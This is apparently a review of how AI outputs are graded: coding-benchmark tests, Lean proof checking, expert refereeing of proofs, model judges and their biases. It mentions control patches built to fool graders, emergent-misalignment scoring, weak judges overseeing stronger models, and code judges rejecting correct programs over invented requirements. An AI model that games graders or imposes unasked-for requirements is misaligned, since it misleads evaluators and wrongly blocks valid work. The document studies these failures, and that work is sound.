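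Le and colleagues also found correct patches that failed because of conflicts between test files. One agent fixed a bug in a web framework and updated a test file to match, which is good practice. The grader then tried to insert the developers' hidden tests into the same file, failed to merge the two versions and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected as many as 32% of cases in a full run. Restoring the original test files before adding the hidden tests prevents them.

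### Testing the tests

As a safeguard, SWE-bench requires that a hidden test fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix. This is necessary, but it checks the test against only two versions of the program. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes a test for the web server Caddy that meets this condition but still grades two patches wrongly. The bug concerns a setting that lists several network addresses. The test ignores their order, so it accepts a patch that the official tests reject for getting the order wrong. It also requires an error when the setting is empty, which nobody had asked for, so it rejects a correct patch.

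If the problem is an unstated name, the designer can tell the agent what it is. SWE-Bench Pro gives long hints of this kind, but *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) argues that they give away parts of the solution. For a task that adds language detection to the tool Ansible, a full hint names the command to run, the languages to prefer and the error to raise. The paper proposes disclosing only the names that the new code and its tests share, along with where each belongs and how to call it. On 131 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, this reduced the number of disclosed names from 17.2 per task to 1.2. GPT-5.6 Luna still solved 69.5% of the tasks, compared with 70% to 73% when it was given broader selections of names.

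A more thorough method is to test the grader on patches whose correct verdict is known. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 tasks that working engineers wrote from scratch. For each task, the grader must give the reference solution a 1 and the untouched code a 0. Nearly half of the tasks also come with control patches: correct solutions that take a different approach, lazy solutions, and solutions designed to fool the grader. The grader must classify all of these correctly before the task is released. The lack of control patches for the other tasks is a real weakness, because Pigott selected the final tasks for being difficult for current models, and that kind of selection tends to concentrate faulty tests.

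## Proof checkers and the grading of written proofs

A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so a wrong program can pass. A mathematical proof covers every case, and a computer can check each step if the proof is in a formal language. Much AI research uses a proof checker called Lean for this.

### What acceptance certifies

Lean treats a proof as an object that either fits a statement or doesn't. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

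```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. The theorem assumes a proof of "A and B", called h, which is a pair with a proof of A on the left and a proof of B on the right. The second line takes the two proofs from h and pairs them in the opposite order.

A small core program, the kernel, checks that `h.right` proves B, that `h.left` proves A, and that, in that order, they prove "B and A". It would reject `⟨h.left, h.right⟩` because the first item must be a proof of B.

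Research proofs contain many such steps, and people rarely write them all by hand. They use language models or tactics, which are programs that search for the steps. Neither has to be reliable, because the kernel checks every step they produce.

But the kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Take the claim that n² − 10 is never negative when n is 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is false, since n = 1 gives −9, yet Lean accepts this:

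```
theorem never_negative (n : Nat) : n^2 - 10 ≥ 0 :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers, which has no negatives, so Lean's subtraction stops at 0 and 1 − 10 equals 0. The second line uses the fact that no natural number is below 0. The proof is valid, but the theorem it proves is different from the original claim. With `Int`, the type of all integers, no proof would exist.

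### Faults in formal benchmarks

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for such errors in five Lean benchmarks. Its programs raised 4,833 warnings and mechanically proved the fault in 398 cases. The audit counted several versions of the same benchmarks separately, so these figures aren't error rates. Half of the 398 cases come from ProverBench, which contained 199 axioms or placeholders. Lean accepts these without proof, so a model could "prove" such a problem by citing the problem's own statement.

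Some faulty statements are vacuous, meaning that nothing satisfies their assumptions. A problem in CombiBench concerned a sequence whose smallest period is N. An early formal version required that the sequence have no period below N but did not exclude 0. Every sequence repeats after 0 steps, so the assumptions contradict each other and any conclusion follows from them.

Other statements are unprovable because they are false. A ProverBench problem about the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy sets u = y − 2x and claims that x + u√3 is always a power of 2 + √3. For the solution x = 0, y = 1, this gives √3, which isn't such a power. The source had swapped x and u. The correct expression, u + x√3, gives 1, the power with exponent 0.

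Unprovable statements lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 20 problems with proven faults. Neither model solved any of the originals, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two. Statements weaker than intended raise scores, and the two effects can partly cancel within one benchmark.

The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the search command `apply?` could report success even though the kernel had not checked a finished proof. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

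### Translating answers into Lean

Language models can now do much of the translation into formal language, called autoformalisation. *JURY-RL* (2026), which produced the earlier result on checking majority answers, turns each majority answer into a formal claim and searches for a Lean proof of it. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for this kind of check, so about 15 in 100 accepted answers are wrong. Since the kernel has checked every accepted proof, most of the errors probably come from the translation.

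Models can also look for bad translations, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems labelled by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. A more concrete method is to try out the definitions. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) uses an audit prompt that suggests checking special cases and trying to prove or disprove them. In the example above, trying n = 1 would have revealed the problem.

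### Grading answers to open problems

A proof checker needs no answer key, so it can grade work on problems that nobody has solved. Scott Aaronson (2026) describes two cases on his blog. In *The Mathocalypse*, he reports that OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a Lean version. The theorem implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, he reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, both with Lean versions. VP ≠ VNP means that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute a matrix's permanent, a relative of the determinant.

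Someone who wants to know whether VP ≠ VNP has been proved can skip the proof and read the formal statement, including its definitions of a computation and its size. Checking the statement takes expertise. If the definition of a computation mistakenly allowed only formulas, which can't reuse intermediate results, the theorem would be weaker, but the kernel would still accept its proof. Once experts have approved a statement, the kernel can check any number of attempted proofs against it, however long or strange they are.

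Much of the new mathematics doesn't come with a complete formal proof. OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count complete Lean certificates for 42% of them in *On mass-produced math*. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. For the other 58% of problems, people or models have to read at least part of the argument.

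### First Proof: expert referees

Most benchmarks still collect proofs in ordinary prose, so the grader has to decide how serious any gap in the reasoning is. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that its contributors have solved but not published. Its first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and Harvard FAS reports that some solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness".

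For the second round, in June, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten problems. Two or three experts refereed each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it. They could judge a solution essentially flawless, request minor revisions, request major revisions, or reject it, and the first two verdicts counted as a pass. Referees who were unsure whether an error was minor had to consider whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without seeing the correction themselves.

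The best system was ProofCouncil, which was built at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University and consults several commercial models. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, credits it with "six or seven" of the ten problems and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro with four or five. The scores are ranges because some solutions were borderline between minor and major revisions. A technical fault caused ProofCouncil to return nothing for one problem, so it passed six or seven of the nine it answered.

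A pass meant the mathematics was right or had only easily fixed errors, not that a journal would have published the paper. On a problem about Möbius bands, ProofCouncil adapted an earlier proof by the problem's author without citing it, in places line by line and with the same labels. The referees still passed ProofCouncil's proof, because under the rules a correct proof could not be graded below "minor revisions" for bad citations.

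Comparison with a reference would have failed on another problem, which asks what probabilities p satisfy a certain inequality. The contributors had proved it for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k and for most values of the form 2/k, where k is a whole number, and found counterexamples for most larger p. The two solutions cover different cases and neither is complete, but all three referees passed ProofCouncil's. A model judge that relies on a human proof can misgrade such solutions. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a judge faulted several proofs for omitting a case that appeared in a fuller human proof. Experts overruled it because the statement didn't ask for that case.

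In the third round, in October, solutions received correctness scores between −1 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. Blank answers scored 0, so a wrong proof could now score lower than a blank answer. ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to First Proof (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the June and October results, since both the problems and the scoring changed.

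### How well models grade prose proofs

The October round took about 30 experts two days, which is far too slow for training. Model graders are fast, but a model that writes good proofs may still grade them poorly. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Luong and colleagues, who created IMO-GradingBench, a set of olympiad proofs marked by experts. They found that Gemini Deep Think was only 50% accurate at grading such proofs, even though it reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

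The June referees noticed that AI solutions often treat routine steps in great detail and skip over the hardest ones. A grader that reads the whole proof at once can easily miss these gaps. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a model split a proof into small modules, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and check the modules separately. In one olympiad proof, this check caught a mismatch between an early lemma and its later use. The lemma showed that a set can't contain both d and −d, but a later step used it as if it showed that all nonzero members of the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could contain 1 and −2.

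On competition proofs, this modular method and an ordinary model judge both found about 90% of the faulty steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers whose authors had later disclosed errors, it found considerably more of the errors than the ordinary judge did.

Another approach is to separate finding possible errors from confirming them. DeepSeekMath-V2, an open model from 2025, was an early example: its developers trained a grader together with a second model that checks whether the reported faults are real. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, have one model propose as many errors as it can find in a proof and another judge whether each is real and serious. They then ask how many invalid proofs a grader can reject while losing at most 5% of the valid ones:

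| Grader (all based on gpt-oss-120b) | Putnam competition problems | First Proof problems |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 0% | 0% |
| Vote over many judgements | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| Separate error finder and checker | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| The same, with a trained checker | 89.6% | 62.3% |

A single judgement scores 0 because it rejects more than the allowed 5% of valid proofs and has no threshold to adjust, so it can stay within the limit only by accepting every proof.

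Suppose a system writes 1,000 proofs and 10 are valid. With the last grader, experts would have to read about 370 invalid proofs to find nine or ten valid ones. With voting, they would have to read about 630 invalid proofs. Nie and colleagues deliberately used weak models, so newer ones should do better. But they chose the thresholds using the correct labels, which nobody has for a new open problem.

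### Systems that certify or decline

A grader can avoid many false positives by accepting only what passes every check. The olympiad system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) runs 64 checks on each proof and accepts it only if at least 60 give a usable verdict and every usable verdict is favourable. But if each check had an independent 1% chance of rejecting a correct proof, the proof would pass 60 checks only 55% of the time.

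Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, built such a system for informal reasoning. It rewrites an answer as a chain of small steps, each justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Specialised model judges check the steps, and the system either certifies the answer or declines. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tried the same design with smaller open models:

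| Models and questions | Initially correct | Precision of certified answers | Not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, HLE-Verified (expert questions) | 83.8% | 91.4% | 43% |
| Open models, GPQA | 56.3% | 87.6% | 65% |
| Open models, AIME 2025 | 48.9% | 94.7% | 79% |
| Open models, MATH-500 subset | 96.7% | 98.5% | 13% |

The AIME precision is based on only 19 certified answers. Theoria also discards many correct answers by declining questions. On HLE-Verified, the original answer was correct for 58 of the 80 questions it declined.

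Simpler methods reach similar precision. Saldivar and Slivinski had Claude Opus rate its confidence in each whole answer, then kept the 105 highest-rated answers, the same number that Theoria had certified. Of these, 92.4% were correct. On GPQA, a vote among eight answers reached 82.9% precision at the same coverage as the open-model system, and the difference in precision between the two is within the margin of error.

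The step-by-step format does help judges catch hidden assumptions. Saldivar and Slivinski planted errors in 95 proofs, and Theoria's judges caught 94.7% of them, while a judge that read the whole proof caught 83.2%. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where Theoria's judges caught 29 of 32 and the other judge caught 20.

A system may decline an answer even though no judge has found fault with it. In a diagnostic run by Gupta and colleagues, 52 of 88 completed problems never reached a judge because the system had failed to write a valid chain of steps. Certification doesn't guarantee a sound argument. An outside model, given the 105 certified GPQA chains without the answer key, accepted at most 67.6% of them, although 87.6% of the answers were correct. Some of those rejections may be the outside model's mistakes, since no person or proof checker examined the chains.

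## Language models as judges

Most of what people ask language models to write, from customer emails to research plans, has no stored answer to check against and no agreed standard like the one mathematicians use to decide whether a proof is valid. Developers often grade this work with a model judge, a language model that follows written instructions to assess another system's output.

### From a prompt to a verdict

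A judge's prompt usually contains the task, the output, the criteria and a format for the verdict. It may also contain a reference, such as a correct answer or a set of rules. Here is a short invented prompt for grading a shop's customer-service model:

```
Grade the reply to this customer.

Suppose a language model has to judge a store's reply to a customer who opened a pair of headphones and asks whether they can return them after 20 days. The reply is "Of course! You have 30 days to return any purchase." The store's policy allows 30 days for unopened goods and 14 days for opened goods. The judge is told to grade whether the reply is correct under the policy and to ignore its tone.

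Give your reasons briefly. Then write PASS or FAIL on the last line.
```

The judge might write:

```
The headphones are open, so the limit is 14 days and 20 days is too late.
FAIL
```

A short program reads the last line of the judge's output and records a 0. The program also needs a rule for judges that ignore the format and write something like "I would fail this reply". The prompt asks for reasons before the verdict because a language model writes one token at a time, and reasons written after the verdict can't affect it.

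Other prompts require a numerical score. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tests models for emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow task a model was trained on. A judge scores each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is above 50. The judge can also label an answer as a refusal, which excludes it from the misalignment rate. If a model gives 10 misaligned answers, 40 harmless ones and 50 refusals, its misalignment rate is 20%, but it would be 10% if refusals counted as harmless.

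A program can also read a score from the probabilities that the judge gives to each possible next token. Suppose a judge scoring a summary from 1 to 5 gives a probability of 0.5 to the token "3", 0.4 to "4" and 0.1 to "5". It would most likely write 3, but the weighted average is

3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.6

In *G-Eval* (2023), Liu, Iter and colleagues introduced a method that averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. This separates outputs that would otherwise tie. GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so the researchers estimated them by asking GPT-4 to score each output 20 times. The method is less informative when the judge writes its reasons first, because the judge then tends to put nearly all the probability on the verdict those reasons support.

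### One output, two outputs or a reference

Scoring outputs one at a time takes only one judgement per output and lets a developer set a pass mark or use the scores as rewards. However, a score of 3 or 70 has no fixed meaning. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score one-sentence interpretations of interviews with maths teachers, and trained people rated 60 of the interpretations. The judge's scores followed the broad differences between models but were often far from the human ratings. Part of this gap probably arose because the people rated how well each sentence preserved nuance, and the judge had no such category. Han and colleagues recommend using judges to weed out weak models.

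Similar outputs are often easier to rank by asking which of two is better. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how to grade legal answers, cites a study in which attorneys ranked answers written at three levels of quality. Pairwise comparison recovered the order better than scores based on written criteria. But comparing every pair among 10 outputs takes 45 judgements, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset any preference for one position. Pairwise comparison also picks a winner when both outputs are bad, as when two replies both promise the headphone customer 30 days.

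Either format can include a reference answer, which suits tasks where someone can write the correct answer in advance, but suits open-ended tasks less well. German examination law, for example, doesn't allow examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, and Nagl rates judges that rely on a reference answer as poor at crediting such solutions when they differ from the reference.

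### Agreement with human preferences

Model judging became common after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* in 2023. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in areas such as writing, maths and coding. Experts and GPT-4 each compared the answers of six models in pairs. When neither judge called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

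With ties included, the two figures fell to 66% and 63%. Agreement also ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. An evaluator can therefore raise overall agreement by including more pairs of unequal models.

Recent judges do about as well on this kind of test. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared a judge's choices of the more helpful response with those of one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, using about 100 comparisons per language. The judge and the speaker chose the same winner in 88% to 93% of cases where neither called a tie.

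For harder material, human graders may disagree too much to provide a clear target. Nagl describes a German practice law exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were an average of 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale.

### Preferring an answer and recognising a correct one

People prefer answers that are clear, detailed and polite as well as true, and they often can't tell whether an answer is true. Someone who doesn't know a shop's return policy may well prefer "Of course! You have 30 days" to a curt but correct refusal. A judge can therefore match people's preferences without being good at detecting errors.

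Tan, Zhuang and colleagues built *JudgeBench* (2024) to test correctness separately. Each pair contains a right and a wrong answer to a difficult question in general knowledge, reasoning, maths or coding. The same model wrote both answers, so style offers few clues about which is right. The benchmark shows each pair in both orders and counts contradictory choices as wrong, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score about 25%. On the 350 pairs written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o chose the right answer 50.9% of the time with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a more elaborate one.

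Models that reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4% and o3-mini 80.9%, and a judge trained by Nvidia reached 81.4% in September 2025. Later models have probably passed that figure.

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) apply a similar design to research in *Tampered ML*. They reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine learning papers and paired each with a copy containing one small edit that makes the method flawed. Claude Opus 5 picked the sound version in 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. The order of the two proposals affected models' choices, and models tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. Human reviewers judged 86% of the pairs they checked to be valid, so some of the failures are due to invalid pairs.

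### What a correct reference adds

The answers being graded can mislead a language model judge, even on problems it can solve itself. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 comparisons of maths answers, although it could solve the problems when asked separately. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then included its solution in the judging prompt, it misjudged only 3 of 20.

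A language model judge works only if it can solve the problem itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues tested this in *No Free Labels* (2025), using 1,200 model responses that people had labelled as correct or incorrect, including responses to new questions on business and finance. A judge could agree well with these labels overall and still do badly on the questions it couldn't answer. This weakness matters most in evaluations of the hardest material.

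Judges graded considerably better when given a correct answer written by a person. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed more closely with the human labels when given high-quality references than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given references written by a model. Chandak and colleagues' answer-matching results are consistent with this. For a fixed benchmark, paying experts to write the answers once may therefore improve the grading more than paying for a larger judge on every run.

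### Judging code without running it

Judges also review programs for which no tests exist. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and asked whether the code met the description. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The table shows the share of correct programs that three of the models rejected on two of the benchmarks:

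| Judge and benchmark | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, MBPP | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |

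GPT-4o accepted fewer than 4% of the buggy programs on these benchmarks even with the shortest prompt, and none when it also had to explain its verdict. The longer prompts mostly made it stricter. In 48% of all wrongful rejections that came with an explanation, the judge gave faulty logic as the reason, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, it cited a requirement that wasn't in the description.

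The experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse. All three prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to inform it. The longest prompt also asked for extra work only after a "no", which may suggest to the model that there is something to fix. Some of the rejections may have been right, since about a tenth of HumanEval's original reference solutions were wrong, but that is far too few to explain rejection rates between 23% and 73%. All the models tested are now old, and a current model that reasons before it answers may behave differently.

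Jin and Chen reduced wrongful rejections by running both the original program and the judge's proposed fix on tests. If the original passed and the fix changed nothing or broke something, they overturned the judge's rejection. On HumanEval, the average share of correct programs rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while acceptance of buggy programs rose slightly for most models. But the filter uses the benchmark's own tests, so much of the gain comes from having those tests. A reviewer without tests would have to rely on ones a model writes from the description.

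### Judging research proposals

A research proposal can't be checked by running tests, and nobody knows in advance whether it will produce useful results. The benchmark *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) therefore uses experts' preferences as its standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments in AI safety, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5.

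The researchers' initial preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements they reported strong confidence in. Baig and colleagues kept only these judgements, required the proposals' scores to differ by at least two points, and limited how often each proposal could appear. They estimate that an expert would match the label on 77% of the remaining 92 pairs.

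Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%. No other model, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5, did clearly better than guessing, and the lowest score was about 41%. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort, so thinking longer seems to have helped it. It scored 58% when it rated each proposal separately, so it did about as well with single-output judging as with pairwise judging.

The failures seem to occur partly because the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question it was written for, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. They often did this even though the grading instructions told them not to focus on it. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

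The gap between 60% and 77% is uncertain. A judge guessing at random on 92 independent pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and these pairs aren't independent, because some proposals appear in up to ten of them. A score slightly below 50% could therefore be bad luck, or it could mean that a model consistently ranks proposals by different criteria from the researchers. The 77% is also indirect, because Baig and colleagues compared scores from different people for pairs from different questions, where no single other researcher had necessarily rated both proposals.

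The labels are also a debatable standard. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes each, plus an hour of discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, which discussion can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about how experiments would turn out, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. In such cases, a model that disagrees with the label may be right.

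*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring results. A model or an expert designs a series of experiments for a research problem, and a separate coding agent carries them out. The score depends on how much compute the researcher needs to reach a set result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This finding doesn't contradict *TASTE*, because choosing the next experiment after seeing the last result is a different skill from picking the better of two plans on paper. But it shows that a low score on *TASTE* isn't evidence of poor research ability in general.

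### Judging a stronger system

As models improve, evaluators may have to rely on judges that are weaker than the systems they grade. The main reason to think this can work is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. A weak judge can also run code, look up sources or ask for more detail.

But checking an answer isn't always easier for a judge than producing one. Suppose a judge solves each problem itself and accepts only answers that match its own. Suppose also that it is right on 70% of problems and that wrong answers never match by chance. A perfect model would then score 70%, because the judge rejects its answer whenever the judge is wrong. A model with 90% accuracy whose errors are unrelated to the judge's would score 63%, and an exact copy of the judge would score 100%. Real judges do more than compare answers, but Krumdick and colleagues' finding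 about questions the judge can't answer is what one would expect if they partly work this way.

Stronger systems also make mistakes that are harder to spot, as Song and colleagues found when models checked their own answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical method of correcting its verdicts can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

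One proposed remedy is debate, in which two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tried this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. With debate, model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

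The judges in that experiment mainly lacked information, which debaters can supply by quoting the text. A judge that can't follow an argument is harder to help. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues again found that debate helped when the judge couldn't see the text. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as maths problems, the results were mixed, and debate didn't reliably beat having the weak judge answer alone.

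## Systematic biases of model judges

A judge's verdict can depend on features unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first, how long it is or who supposedly wrote it. Random errors partly average out over a large benchmark, but these biases don't, because they tend to shift verdicts in the same direction. To test for a bias, researchers change only the suspect feature and see whether the verdict changes.

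Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, whose labels reflect human preference; JudgeBench, whose labels reflect correctness; and RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Every judge graded each pair once for comparison with the labels. Most also graded the MT-Bench and JudgeBench pairs three to five times in both orders. The researchers limited or switched off the models' reasoning where they could, so the same models may behave differently when they reason first.

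### Position: a swap test

Suppose a judge compares answers from models X and Y on 100 questions, once with X's answer first and once with Y's first:

| Winner with X first | Winner with Y first | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | 45 |
| Y | Y | 25 |
| X | Y | 24 |
| Y | X | 6 |

The judge reversed its verdict on 30 questions when the answers were swapped, choosing the first answer both times on 24 of them and the second both times on 6. X wins 69% of comparisons when it comes first and 51% when it comes second, so an evaluator who used only one order could get a win rate 9 points above or below the 60% average. Over all 200 verdicts, the judge chose the first answer 59% of the time, 9 points above an even split.

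If the 30 reversals had split 15 to 15, the lean would be zero and X would win 60% in either order, but 30 verdicts would still depend on the order. Norman and colleagues found a similar case in Minimax M2.7, which had a lean of only 0.02 on MT-Bench but reversed 18.1% of its verdicts. Some of those reversals are probably noise, since its verdicts also varied when it judged the same pair again in the same order.

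In 2023, Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 chose the same answer both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 24%. This was a hard test, because position matters most when the answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). In Norman and colleagues' study, judges reversed an average of 10% of their verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 4% on both, while GPT-4o-mini reached 38% on JudgeBench.

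Other recent tests found much higher rates. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that four judges of summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts when they had to pick a winner. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found reversals on 55.4% of pairs in a panel of four older open models. Noise alone can't explain a rate above 50%, because a judge that picks X with probability p regardless of order reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

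The direction of position bias also varies between judges. The open models chose the first answer 78% of the time, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever answer came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders on one. An evaluator therefore can't correct every judge with the same adjustment.

A judge may reverse its verdict when the order of the options is swapped, even if it has found the decisive flaw. Ebadian and colleagues examined pairs of research proposals for which a model picked the sound one in only one order. In 92.0% of Opus 4.6's correct verdicts on such pairs, its explanation identified the planted flaw, yet it chose the flawed proposal when the order was swapped. Opus 4.6 reversed only 2.2% of its verdicts on JudgeBench, so a low reversal rate on one task doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. *On the Position Bias of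 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that reason at length are almost immune to position bias, but it tested them on multiple-choice questions and sets of documents, not on judging pairs of answers.

### Repeatable verdicts and unstable rankings

A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but still biased. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had the largest lean, 0.192, even though its repeatability was 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a lean of 0.125.

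The exact size of these leans is doubtful. When a judge has to pick a winner, the lean can't exceed half the reversal rate. In the example above, it would reach 0.15 if all 30 reversals favoured the first answer. Qwen 3 8B reversed 18.9% of its MT-Bench verdicts, which allows a lean of at most 0.095. Its reported lean is larger, so the two figures must have been calculated with different rules for ties or from different comparisons. The reversal rates are still enough to show the problem, as Qwen 3 8B reversed 36.7% of its verdicts on JudgeBench.

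Norman and colleagues also ranked the judges by Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement much as Scott's π does. Their headline finding is that rankings shift by up to 14 places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, from 5th on MT-Bench to 19th on JudgeBench (20th in one of the paper's tables). But its 5th place means little, because all 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench, with an average gap of less than 0.01 between neighbours. On JudgeBench, scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The two benchmarks also measure different abilities.

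Much of the study's gap of 34 to 41 points between raw agreement and κ on MT-Bench may come from how ties are treated. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while κ apparently includes them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with three equally likely verdicts, 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.77, and the judge with 84.9% agreement had a κ of only 0.51.

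### Length

To isolate the effect of length, Zheng and colleagues made 23 answers longer without making them better. Each answer contained a list, and they added a reworded copy of it with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version higher in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2.

Norman and colleagues instead measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge. They contrast this with 2023 work in which such effects accounted for 20% to 40% of the variance, but the figures can't be compared directly because a correlation has to be squared to give a share of variance. A correlation of 0.011 corresponds to a share of about 0.01%, and a 20% share corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45.

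The converted figures make the drop look even larger, but a correlation doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality. Better answers are often longer because they cover more, so even a fair judge should show some positive correlation. A value near zero for all 21 judges is surprising and may partly reflect how the study combined the two orders. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their one prompt and one measure. Length probably matters less than it did in 2023, but repeating the padding test on current judges would provide better evidence.

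### The judge's own outputs

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models preferred their own summaries of news articles. Fine-tuning models to recognise their own text increased this preference roughly in line with their ability to recognise it. The researchers took this as initial evidence that models prefer their own outputs because they recognise them.

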